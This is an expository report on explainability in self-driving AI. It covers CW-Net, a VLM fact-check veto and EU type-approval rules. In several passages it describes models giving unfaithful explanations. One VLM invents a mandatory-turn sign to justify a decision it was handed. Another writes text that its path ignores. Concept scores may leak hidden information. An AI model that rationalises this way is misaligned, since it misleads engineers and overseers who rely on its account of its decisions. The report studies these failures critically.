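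Consistency is also weaker than faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues call a model faithful if changing its written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" would make the car turn right, with no way for the image to restore the original path. They prove that a faithful model is always consistent, but acknowledge that a consistent model may not be faithful. A model could choose its path from the images alone, write a matching sentence and score 100% for consistency. AutoVLA came close to this in the KAIST study, where its text and path usually agreed about the side but negating the text hardly moved the path. Testing whether training with Pinocchio makes the path depend on the text would require editing the trained planner's text, as the KAIST team did with AutoVLA.

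### Explanations written with the outcome known

A driving model learns how to explain itself partly from training examples, which another model usually writes. Zhou and colleagues had a large VLM write AutoVLA's training explanations and gave the VLM the human driver's actual action as a hint, which reduced nonsensical output. Nvidia took more care with Alpamayo-R1, requiring people and language models to pick possible causes from the two seconds before a decision and to use later footage only to identify what the driver decided.

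Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, tested whether knowing the outcome distorts an explanation. They selected 100 scenes with hard braking, stops or sharp turns, and had the same VLM explain twice what the car should do in each scene. The only difference between the two prompts was that one included ten points from the path the driver then took. Two people rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them.

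Raters identified a severe hallucination, meaning an invented object, sign or event that mattered to the decision, in 50% of their ratings when the prompt included the path and in 29% when it did not. In one example, the VLM's explanation for a turn cited a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. When the raters compared the two explanations for each scene side by side, they preferred the one written without the path in 60.5% of their judgements and the one written with it in 24%.

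The VLM therefore rationalised, inventing evidence for a decision it had already been given. But the raters did not see the driver's actual path, so they could give high marks to a convincing explanation of the wrong manoeuvre. Hiding the outcome from the VLM reduces invented evidence, but some explanations may then justify something the driver did not do. Even with the outcome hidden, a 29% rate of severe errors is high for training material.

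The study gives only indirect evidence on whether a model learns to rationalise from explanations written with the driver's path in view. Huang and colleagues trained models to choose among several possible paths for a scene. One model learned from examples in which the teacher saw the options before it reasoned, and another from examples in which the teacher had to commit to a decision before seeing them. The second model chose the right path 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the first, and its reasoning scored higher for how well the scene supported it (0.91 compared with 0.62 on a scale to 1). But each model was tested with the options shown at the same point as in its training, so the order during the test may account for some of the gap. The AI model that graded the reasoning had also written the training examples. Neither model was trained on explanations written with the driver's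 path in view.

### A correct description is not the reason for a stop

Suppose a driving VLA comes to the street with the two parked vans, writes "Slow down because a woman is stepping out from between the vans" and slows down. Its sentence is better evidence about perception than one from a separate VLM, because the sentence and the car's path draw on the same encoder. If the sentence disappears when engineers remove the woman from the image, they know that information about her reached the language model. But the car might have slowed for another reason, such as the narrow gap, the dusk or a car braking further ahead.

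The KAIST team changed the text while keeping the image, and changed the image while letting the model write new text. A further test would keep the original sentence in place after removing the woman. Together, these runs would show what the path depends on:

| Image | Sentence in front of the path | If only the image controls the path | If only the sentence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman present | Slow down for the woman | Slows | Slows |
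| Woman present | The road is clear | Slows | Drives on |
| Woman removed | Slow down for the woman | Drives on | Slows |
| Woman removed | The road is clear | Drives on | Drives on |

If the car slows in all four runs, neither the woman nor the sentence caused it to slow. If the image alone controls the path, the sentence may still be true, because the car did slow for the woman. But engineers would learn this by removing her, not by reading the sentence, and they would have to repeat the test for every kind of scene where they wanted to rely on the text.

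An omission in the text does not necessarily mean a missed detection either. Nvidia deliberately left everything that does not affect the decision out of its training sentences, so Alpamayo may detect a pedestrian on the pavement and not mention her. The text also seems to omit things that do affect the decision. In Foutter and colleagues' scenes with painted hazards, the planner trained with Pinocchio produced a path that responded properly in 21 of 66 cases, but its text gave the hazard as the reason in only five of those. In the other 16, the car may have slowed or swerved by chance, or the model may have reacted to a hazard that was missing from its text.

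## Two systems that make the car's driving depend on the explanation

A driving VLA can produce nearly the same path without its written reason. Two other systems make the path depend on the explanation. One scores every candidate path using only a list of named concepts. The other has a VLM write down facts about the scene, and a fixed rule rejects paths that contradict them. Both systems act on a planner, and neither explains the boxes and labels of a perception network. They are still relevant to perception because they raise the question of whether an explanation that determines the car's behaviour must also be true.

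### How the Concept-Wrapper Network scores a path

The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, comes from MIT and the self-driving company Motional. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) first described it in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and Nature published the final version in September 2026. CW-Net fits onto a planner that works by comparing candidate paths. The planner's earlier layers turn the scene and a candidate path $k$ into a list of internal numbers, $h_k$. Its last layer, the reward layer $R$, turns this list into a score, and the planner picks the path with the highest score:

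$$k^* = \arg\max_k R(h_k)$$

Nobody can read the numbers in $h_k$, so nobody can tell why one path scored higher than another. CW-Net keeps the earlier layers and replaces $R$ with two new parts. A concept classifier $C$ turns $h_k$ into one number per concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer $R'$ then computes the score from these numbers alone:

$$k^* = \arg\max_k R'\big(C(h_k)\big)$$

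Suppose $R'$ is a weighted sum of two concepts, with weights of −2 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and −3 for "close to cyclist". For a path that continues along the lane, $C$ outputs 0.8 and 0.1, which gives a score of −1.9. For a path that stops early, it outputs 0.2 and 0.1, which gives −0.7, so the car stops. An engineer can see that the stopped vehicle made the car stop, and can check this by overwriting the 0.8 with 0.1. The score for continuing then rises to −0.5, and the car drives on.

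According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained the classifier on 130 million labelled driving scenes and designed CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions. In the preprint, CW-Net and the original planner agreed 94–95% of the time.

CW-Net uses a fixed list of concepts and produces no sentences or images, so it is not generative AI. Like the map from ResNet18 to CLIP, it reads concepts from a network's internal numbers, but its concepts feed into the decision, while the CLIP map runs beside the network. This built-in connection to behaviour makes CW-Net a useful comparison for generated explanations, which usually lack it.

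### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and tested it on a private track with a safety driver, who could see the concepts on a display. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and is one of the study's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with "notable gaps".

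In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. The researchers refuted this theory by removing the cone, since the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" as the reason instead, although there was no such vehicle. To test that explanation, the researchers would have had to lower the value of "approaching stopped vehicle" and see whether the car drove on, which removing the cone did not do.

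In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, and the driver took this to mean that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. The driver became more careful after seeing that the display showed a low value for "close to cyclist". A later analysis found that the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and that a rule-based backup system had applied the brakes.

The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the developers had not configured the planner to use cyclist data. Tomov also writes that the car detected the cyclist properly. The fault was therefore in the handover from perception to planning, and better cameras or a better detector would not have fixed it. MIT News describes the cause differently, writing that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect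 the cyclist", which sounds like a perception fault.

The cyclist test is the strongest of the three because the car's behaviour looked safe to the driver. It also contradicts Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The braking in this test came from a separate system that CW-Net does not cover, so the claim holds at most for braking by the planner.

The test with parked cars is weaker evidence for the design because it used a variant in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the original reward layer. The original layer still chose the path, so the concepts could not have influenced the driving and were only a post-hoc explanation. Kenny and colleagues also dropped a fourth braking event from the analysis, which may make the results look tidier than the full record.

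### What the online studies measured

The preprint also describes an online study that measured how strongly 120 people agreed with a mistaken belief about the car's behaviour. The average rating was 3.37 among people who saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who did not.

The published version reports other studies, as The Rundown describes. In one, 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts predicted what the car would do. Another analysed responses from 99 people and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The concept explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour, including during surprising events. However, a person was driving in the larger study's public-road recordings, so participants were not watching the planner control the car.

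The comparison with speed and steering makes it less likely that just any extra information would have helped as much. The researchers could also have shown some participants concepts from a different scene. If those had weakened the mistaken belief just as much, people would have been reacting to the presence of another explanation, and it would hardly have mattered whether the concepts were right. None of these studies addressed whether CW-Net prevents crashes. The Rundown adds that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and time is short when a car is about to make a mistake.

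### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful", which provides "certain guarantees around the explanations". These guarantees come from the reward layer receiving only the concept values, so if the score of a path changes, at least one of those values must have changed. This remains true when the classifier recognises a concept that isn't there. In the cone test, "the car stopped because the value for 'approaching stopped vehicle' was high" could be a correct account of the planner's decision even though there was no stopped vehicle ahead.

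Such errors were common in the preprint's results. Across the concepts, the classifier had 23% precision and 77% recall. For a concept present in 100 scenes, the classifier would find it in 77, but would also report it in about 258 scenes where it was absent. MIT News nevertheless writes that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in many settings. According to The Rundown, the Nature paper's supplementary results also show classification errors.

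The low precision may partly reflect how rare the concepts are, as with the ResNet18 monitor's false alarms. If a concept occurs in only 1% of scenes, false alarms in just 2.6% of the others are enough to make precision this low. Still, when a concept lights up on the display, there is only about a one-in-four chance that it is on the road.

The cyclist concept did far worse than the average. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.00, so the classifier made practically no correct detections of it. The value would probably have been low for any cyclist, not just the one in the track test. If the planner gets no cyclist data, the classifier has almost nothing from which to recognise a cyclist. An engineer who had seen the score in the accuracy tables would have had a reason to check the planner's inputs before anyone drove towards a cyclist. The score alone would not have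 identified the cause, because an F1 of zero can also result from other problems, such as too few labelled examples.

There is also a more basic doubt about whether the numbers mean what their names suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied image classifiers with the same structure as CW-Net: a frozen network, a concept layer and a new output layer. They showed that even random concepts can give competitive accuracy. Suppose a network's internal numbers are 3 and 1, and someone defines two meaningless concepts:

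$$\text{"rain"} = 2a_1 - a_2 = 5, \qquad \text{"tree"} = a_1 + a_2 = 4$$

The next layer can add the two values and divide by three to recover $a_1 = 3$, then subtract to get $a_2 = 1$. It can then produce the same output as the original output layer because it has the same information, although the concepts have nothing to do with rain or trees. Real networks have many more internal numbers, but these often vary in only a few independent ways, so a modest number of random concepts may preserve most of the information. The 94–95% agreement with the original planner is therefore good evidence that CW-Net drives much as before, but weak evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

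CW-Net's classifier learned its concepts from labelled driving scenes, so they are not random. A learned concept can still carry more information than its name implies, which researchers call leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments using concepts from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode this information in small variations in the aggressiveness score. Similarly, a driving model's value for "approaching stopped vehicle" might be 0.74 when a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb and 0.71 when nobody is there. The reward layer could use the difference to slow down for the pedestrian, while the driver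 sees about 0.7 both times and concludes that the car is reacting to a vehicle.

Parisini and colleagues found that leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. No fixed list can cover everything that matters on a street. They prevent leakage in some models by training the two parts separately and reducing each concept to yes or no, so that it can't carry hidden variations. This usually makes the model less accurate at its task.

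In the CW-Net preprint, the concepts were often wrong, yet the planner nearly always agreed with the original. Leakage is one possible explanation, since the concept values may have contained enough extra information to make up for the errors. Alternatively, the errors may rarely have changed which path scored highest. Engineers could investigate by correcting a wrong concept by hand and checking whether the path changes as the concept's name implies. Parisini and colleagues consider a model's response to such interventions the only robust indicator of whether this kind of model is interpretable. The CW-Net preprint reports no such test. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) breaks down the internal numbers of an end-to-end driving model into concepts and reports the effect of changing them. Interventions on concepts linked to errors made the model better at avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable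 area and obeying traffic lights.

Even a successful intervention would explain only the planner with CW-Net installed. The original planner may have stopped near the cone for a reason that none of the concepts captures. This would not matter if Motional deployed the version with CW-Net, but if the company used CW-Net to debug the original planner, its engineers would have to confirm each explanation on the original as well.

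### A fact sheet that can veto a path

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, left the planner as it was and built a check around it. Their team comes from two German universities of applied sciences and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. This system does use a generative model, and it works as follows:

1. Drive-JEPA, an end-to-end planner, uses images from the front camera to propose 32 paths for the next four seconds, and gives each a score.
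2. A fine-tuned version of Nvidia's VLM Cosmos-Reason2 receives images from three cameras and writes a fact sheet. It lists the traffic light and its stop line, the vehicle ahead, the adjacent lanes, the free width on either side, the position and speed of other road users, and the free distance to the first point where the car must stop.
3. Ordinary software simulates how the car would follow each path and compares the result with the fact sheet.
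4. The software removes every path that breaks one of five rules.
5. The car follows the remaining path with the highest score. If no path remains, it follows the planner's original choice.

The five rules require that the car

- keeps every corner within the stated free width, with a tolerance of 0.5 metres
- stays at least 0.5 metres away from every road user on the sheet, assuming that they keep moving at the stated speed
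- does not drive in an oncoming lane
- stops before the line at a red light
- goes no more than 3 metres beyond the stated free distance.

A language model thus supplies the facts, and the software applies rules that people wrote and can read. For the woman stepping out from between two vans, the sheet might list her as 12 metres ahead and moving into the lane. The software would then remove the paths that pass too close to her and record which rule each one broke. An engineer who asks why the car did not drive on gets a true answer, because the recorded rule is the one the software used to remove that path.

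However, if all 32 paths would hit her, step 5 removes them all, and the car takes the path it would have taken without the check. Jain and colleagues also tested a simpler version that keeps the chosen path but shortens it to end within 3 metres of the stated free distance. In both versions the VLM worked offline on stored images, so the experiments do not show that it could write the sheet fast enough for a moving car.

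### What the facts contributed

The researchers tested the check on navhard, a benchmark of 225 groups of difficult scenes. Each group starts with a real camera frame and continues with computer-generated images of situations that could follow. The score penalises collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and running red lights, and also includes progress and comfort.

The planner often fails on these scenes, so choosing almost any other path might raise the score even if the facts were useless. Jain and colleagues therefore built a matched control that switches to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. They also ran the check with exact facts, computed from maps and human annotations, to see how well it could work if the VLM made no mistakes.

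| Facts used by the check | Score | Gain over no check (95% interval) | Gain over the matched control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | – | – |
| Written by the VLM | 43.6 | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Exact | 45.6 | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

With the VLM's facts, the interval for the gain over the matched control includes zero, so the facts may or may not have helped. With exact facts, the interval is clearly above zero, so the rules appear sound and the benefit depends on correct input. When Jain and colleagues ran the check on facts from unrelated scenes, it scored 3.5 points lower than with the VLM's facts for the right scene. Wrong facts therefore do harm, but this does not show that the VLM's facts are good enough to help.

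On real frames, the VLM missed 35% of red lights, and 23% of the red lights it reported were not there. It also described the road as clear in 20% of the real scenes where the car had to stop. On computer-generated frames, it missed only 11% of red lights, so a test that used only such images would have made it look much safer. Before fine-tuning, the VLM rarely wrote a readable fact sheet.

One more round of training made the VLM better at recognising traffic lights, stop lines and distant vehicles, but the check's gain on navhard fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points. Both figures are uncertain, so the fall may be due to chance. The extra training may also have corrected facts that seldom affect which path the car takes. If a single line of the sheet decides the path, average accuracy is a poor measure of how much the check will help.

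The check changed the path in 1,221 of the 5,912 navhard frames. In 40% of these, the simulator confirmed the reason, meaning the removed path would have failed the corresponding test. The reasons in the other 60% may still have been based on true facts. For example, a path that passes 0.3 metres from a real pedestrian breaks the distance rule without causing a collision, so the simulator would not confirm the reason. Still, a reviewer who reads in the log that the car avoided a red light cannot assume there was one.

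Jain and colleagues also gave the facts to two learned components, and training determined how each component used them. The first, a re-ranker, chose among the planner's 32 paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of the frames, but its chosen path agreed with the fact sheet in only about half of the frames. It scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without. The second, the planner's own scoring layer retrained with the facts as an input, did no better. Both components performed worse than the unmodified planner even without the facts, so a better design might make good use of the facts. The results still illustrate that facts can change a model's choice without making the choice agree with them, and in that case nobody can say which fact led to which path.

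Larger improvements came from components that did not use the facts. A new component for scoring paths and another that keeps successive plans consistent raised the navhard score from 41.2 to 51.8, and adding the rule that shortens paths raised it only to 52.2. On navtest, a set of mostly easier real scenes, the same rule lowered the score from 90.2 to 88.2 because it sometimes stopped the car too early. The rule gained 3.7 points on the 344 navtest scenes that the original planner had failed, but facts from other scenes worked about as well there, probably because stopping earlier tends to help when the planner is about to make a mistake, whatever explanation is given. The VLM's free distance was also less reliable in rare types of scene. It was accurate to within 2 metres in about half of the rare navhard groups, compared with nine in ten of the common ones.

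### A traceable explanation and a correct one

Both systems make the car's decisions traceable, meaning an engineer can follow a decision back to the concept or fact that determined it. But neither guarantees that the concept or fact correctly describes the street.

The two systems also differ in what they trace. CW-Net traces every choice the planner makes, but only back to a number, such as 0.8 for "approaching stopped vehicle", and that number may contain hidden information. The fact check produces statements that people can compare with a map, such as a red light with its stop line 18 metres ahead, but it explains only the paths it removes or shortens. In almost four-fifths of the navhard frames it changed nothing, so it made the planner's choice no less opaque.

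Neither trace shows what happened in the perception stage. If the fact check stops the car at a red light, engineers know that the VLM reported the light and that the planner's preferred path would have crossed the line, but not whether Drive-JEPA's encoder missed the light or its scoring layer gave it too little weight.

Consider the woman between the vans again, and suppose CW-Net's list includes a concept for nearby pedestrians. What engineers find afterwards depends on the kind of error:

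| What happened | Trace from CW-Net | Trace from the fact check |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognised her | High value for the pedestrian concept | Path removed for passing too close to her |
| The system missed her | Low value for the pedestrian concept | No entry |
| The system reported a pedestrian on an empty road | High value for the pedestrian concept | Path removed for passing too close to a pedestrian |

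The false report is fairly easy to find. The car slows down for no visible reason, an engineer looks up the cause, and the recording shows an empty road. A miss is harder to find because the trace looks the same as on a street without pedestrians. Jain and colleagues also note that a missed fact produces no change in their system. Hazards are also missing from the trace if the fact sheet has no field for them or CW-Net's list has no concept for them.

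Noticing a miss requires a second source of information about the street. Jain and colleagues used maps and annotations for 1,600 scenes to measure how often the VLM was wrong. In CW-Net's cyclist test, the low value for "close to cyclist" was alarming only because the safety driver could see a cyclist ahead. A robotaxi without a safety driver has nobody on board to compare the value with the street.

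## What vehicle regulators ask to see

A vehicle authority has to assess a car before it carries passengers, and the law determines what evidence the authority can demand. Keser and colleagues looked to the EU's AI Act for a duty to make perception explainable. The Act contains one, but that duty applies to cars only indirectly. A separate EU regulation on driverless vehicles lists what manufacturers must submit, and little of it concerns the internal workings of a neural network.

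### How far the AI Act reaches into cars

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a robotaxi operator, not a passenger or pedestrian. The developer must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could endanger people. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

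The words "where applicable" allow for a detector without this ability. Its manufacturer could plausibly comply by telling the operator how many pedestrians the detector misses at night, how much worse it performs in snow and what a confidence score of 0.72 means. An operator needs these facts to decide when to keep cars off the road, but they don't explain why the detector missed the woman between the two vans.

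This modest duty does not bind cars directly. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists product laws that have their own long-established approval systems, including the EU's laws on vehicle type approval and general vehicle safety. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products covered by these laws from most of the Act. In the original version, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 applied in full, which left out Article 13.

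*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) revised that list in July 2026 but did not add Article 13. It did add Article 60a, which lets member states allow road tests of AI in Section B products to check the AI against Articles 8 to 15. A developer could therefore volunteer a car for a transparency test under Article 13, although that article does not yet apply to the car. The regulation also postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028, which makes little difference to cars because most of those requirements don't apply to them directly.

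Article 13 may still come to apply to cars indirectly. Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* amends the EU's general vehicle safety law so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under that law for AI systems that are safety components. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026. The Commission could copy Article 13, adapt it or conclude that manufacturers already provide enough information. According to a recital in the July regulation, vehicle rules are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", but the recital is not binding and gives no date.

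The July regulation also clarified which AI systems count as safety components. A driverless car's perception network almost certainly counts, because its failure endangers people. A VLM that only tells passengers why the car stopped probably doesn't, since the recitals exclude systems that only assist users. If the same VLM could reject a planned path, as in Jain and colleagues' fact check, it would probably count. Developers may therefore face stricter rules for explanations that affect how the car drives than for those that only inform passengers.

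### The documents behind an EU approval

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the type approval of automated driving systems that need no human supervision. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and cars that park themselves. It allows manufacturers to register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The European Commission had planned to produce rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for unlimited numbers, but only for automated parking. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish Transport Agency, assumes in its planning that future rules for unlimited series will resemble the current ones.

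A manufacturer prepares three sets of documents. A short information document becomes part of the approval. A longer package describes the system and its safety concept, meaning the measures that keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk. The authority must keep this package available for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps the confidential analyses but must let the authority inspect them.

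The safety concept must cover hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as "false/missed detection", one of the regulation's examples. A detector may miss the woman between the vans even though the computer and cameras are working as designed, and the manufacturer must have planned for such a miss.

Several clauses bear on explaining what the AI does. (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

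| What the manufacturer must provide | What an authority could learn about a perception network |
|---|---|
| A list of all sensed variables, with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS behaviour" | Anything from one sentence to a detailed account, depending on what counts as a variable |
| A diagram that covers perception and the "Characterisation of Decision-making" | Which parts the system has and what they pass to each other |
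| Evidence of "the means by which they determined the realisation of the ADS logic" | Presumably how the developers trained and tested the network |
| An analysis that covers "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment" | Known perception failures and how the car responds to them |
| An argument for the safety concept that is "understandable and logical" | Whether the argument makes sense, which people can judge without understanding the network |

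The first clause comes closest to requiring manufacturers to explain AI decisions. Read literally, the clause is impossible to meet for a camera network, because even the small YOLO detector takes in about 600,000 numbers per image, and the effect of each depends on the others. If the manufacturer treats a whole camera image as one variable, it could satisfy the clause with a single sentence, "The cameras detect road users, and the car brakes for those in its path."

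An intermediate level of description would be more informative. For Uber's system, a description of how an object's label affected the car would have included the fact that the software treated objects labelled "other" as stationary. An assessor might have questioned that rule before Uber tested the car on public roads. End-to-end models, however, may have no readable labels to describe.

The diagram raises a similar problem. It must show the function of each "unit", which the regulation defines as the smallest part that assessors treat as a single entity. A modular system might have separate units for detection, tracking and planning, while a driving VLA could be a single unit that takes in camera images and outputs a path. Authorities could receive the least detail about the systems that are hardest to inspect. According to CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of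 Automated Driving Systems*, a page on a European website about automated mobility, the Commission has published guidance with six appendices of examples and other resources.

The authority spot-checks the documents, rather than examining every one in depth, to establish that the argument is sound and that the manufacturer has put it into practice. It also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its processes for designing, testing, releasing and monitoring the driving system. A manufacturer that passes the audit receives a certificate valid for up to three years. In March 2026, the European Commission widened the requirement for safety arrangements with suppliers to cover any organisation involved in developing, making or operating the system. This would include a company that supplies only the perception network.

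An audit can establish whether a company investigates cases where its system missed a pedestrian and adds them to its tests. This process makes engineers more likely to find a fault, but it is not evidence that they understand it.

### A pedestrian test in numbers

The European Commission is more exact about behaviour. When a pedestrian steps into the car's lane, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than a certain threshold. For a car with belted passengers, the threshold works out as

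$$T = \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed relative to the pedestrian in metres per second, and $\beta$ is its full braking deceleration, 6 m/s². The other terms allow $\rho = 0.1$ seconds for braking to begin and $\tau = 0.3$ seconds for it to reach full strength. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the threshold is

$$T = \frac{13.9}{12} + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.41 \text{ seconds}$$

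The car must therefore avoid the woman between the vans, in any weather or light, if she enters its lane more than about 20 metres ahead and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At 30 frames per second, that gives the perception network about 21 frames in which to recognise her. If the vans leave her visible for less time than that, the car only has to slow by 20 km/h before it hits her, so a car travelling at 50 km/h could hit her at 30 km/h and still meet the requirement.

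To approve a car, an authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests relevant to the car's operational design domain; simulations alone are not enough. The test targets include a stationary pedestrian dummy, one crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h and obstacles such as a fallen bicycle. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout, which makes it harder to tune a car to one known test. Manufacturers must also demonstrate "adequate robustness of the perceptions systems" against sensor malfunctions and bad conditions.

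The regulation's examples of ordinary traffic include pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which Uber's system did not provide for. The minimum set of tests does not include a person pushing a bicycle, but the authority can add such a test. For untested situations, the manufacturer must convince the authority by other means that the car remains under safe control.

Such tests can expose a shortcut even if nobody can explain the network. The imaginary network that stops for wet roads and ignores pedestrians would fail its first test on a dry track. The regulation requires tests in different environmental conditions, so the authority would have a good chance of catching it. But the testers have to vary the feature the network wrongly relies on. If the network recognises test dummies by a detail that real people lack, more tests with the same dummies will not reveal the shortcut.

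Generated scenes can add evidence where physical tests are difficult or dangerous. The manufacturer must show that the simulation matches reality for each scenario it is used to test, and the regulation lists detection rate as one possible measure. If the simulation involves chance, engineers must measure how much its results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. To repeat a run of an image generator, they would need to record at least the model version, prompt and random seed. Most of the generated test scenes discussed earlier would need much more comparison with real failures to meet these requirements.

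### What the car must record

The European Commission's regulation requires driverless cars to record 17 kinds of event, such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a system failure. Each entry contains the date, time, position and software version and, "as appropriate", the reason for the event.

That reason is the closest thing in the regulation to an explanation of a single decision. A useful entry might record that the car braked because its software predicted a collision with object 14. A manufacturer could instead have a language model write "braked for a pedestrian", and the regulation has no test for whether that sentence reflects what caused the braking. An investigator should therefore find out which part of the software wrote the entry and whether that part had access to the signal that triggered the brakes.

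The required record would have been too sparse to explain the Tempe crash. It might have included the start of the emergency and the collision, but label changes are not among the 17 events. Uber's software changed the object's label several times within about a second, and timestamps need a resolution of only one second. The NTSB could reconstruct those changes because Uber's own logs were far more detailed than this legal minimum.

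After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay and certain other safety problems within a month. It also submits a yearly report with figures per hour or kilometre, and authorities can ask for the data behind it. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian but passes her without incident, the manufacturer need not report it. Such silent failures, which researchers look for in recorded footage, may therefore stay out of the official record until one causes an incident.

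### Judging the car by its behaviour

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU has adapted to opaque driving systems without making them transparent. He builds on Jenna Burrell's three reasons why people cannot see how algorithms work: companies keep them secret, most people lack the technical skills to read them, and machine learning can produce systems that even experts struggle to interpret. Eriksson adds that some behaviour is opaque because it emerges only when a machine interacts with an open environment such as a street.

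In his analysis, the regulation addresses this opacity by restricting where the car may drive, assessing its overall behaviour rather than how its components work, and continuing the assessment after the car is on sale. He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty about safety, and that the public become subjects in an experiment that continues on the road.

The regulation's text largely supports his point about components, with a partial exception. Authorities must imitate the faulty output of an individual unit to check how the car reacts. In a modular system, testers could use the same technique to delete a pedestrian from the detector's list and see whether another sensor makes the car stop. This would not show them why a detector misses pedestrians.

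Regulators have good reasons to judge behaviour first. A track test doesn't depend on whether a heat map or a written explanation is faithful, and an authority that approved cars because their explanations were plausible could easily approve an unsafe one. But a car can also behave well despite a fault. In the robotaxi test with the cyclist, an authority that looked only at the stop would have passed the car without knowing that its safety depended on the backup system.

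Eriksson's claim that uncertainty remains after approval is hard to dispute, because the evidence needed to remove it would take too long to collect. The regulation's suggested target is one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years to accumulate those hours, with no software change affecting safety during that time.

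Some of the learning must therefore happen on public roads, as it does with new medicines after approval. Unlike patients, who usually know they are taking a new medicine, pedestrians have no say in which cars drive past. Public access to the results therefore matters more, but the regulation only requires manufacturers to report to authorities and doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

### Rules outside the EU

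Other jurisdictions also concentrate on performance and incidents. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems that would require a safety management audit, a safety case, tests and reports on vehicles in use. The safety case would have to cover perception, but manufacturers could support it with performance data without necessarily explaining individual outputs.

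Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents, but leaves later rules to specify much of the technical evidence. It does not specifically require anyone to explain a perception network's outputs.

In the United States, carmakers have traditionally certified their own vehicles against federal standards instead of seeking approval first. Since 2021, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It can also investigate defects and order recalls. This system produces evidence about perception mainly after something has gone wrong.

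California issues its own permits for self-driving cars, and its vehicle code requires the cars to store sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision. The data must remain available for three years. This rule is especially useful for studying perception, because engineers can run the data through the network again, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, or remove a suspected cause and see whether the output changes. They cannot do this with the EU's list of events, which contains no images or lidar data.

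### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The driver must watch the road while using it, so it falls outside Regulation 2022/1426, which covers vehicles that drive without supervision. UN Regulation 171, which sets international rules for driver assistance, had already removed many of the earlier limits on such systems. Avenoso (2026) objects in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that Europe relaxed these limits without improving how it monitors safety.

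The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has not told the public how it evaluated Tesla's Full Self-Driving or why it considers the system safe. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, obtained emails showing that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the documents confidential. Both RDW and Tesla argued that publishing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Experts in European vehicle safety law said RDW was using trade secrecy to withhold far too much.

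Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given several European authorities inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW replied that it had not relied on those figures and had done "extensive testing" of its own on closed tracks and public roads. But it did not disclose how it measured safety, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests were demanding enough.

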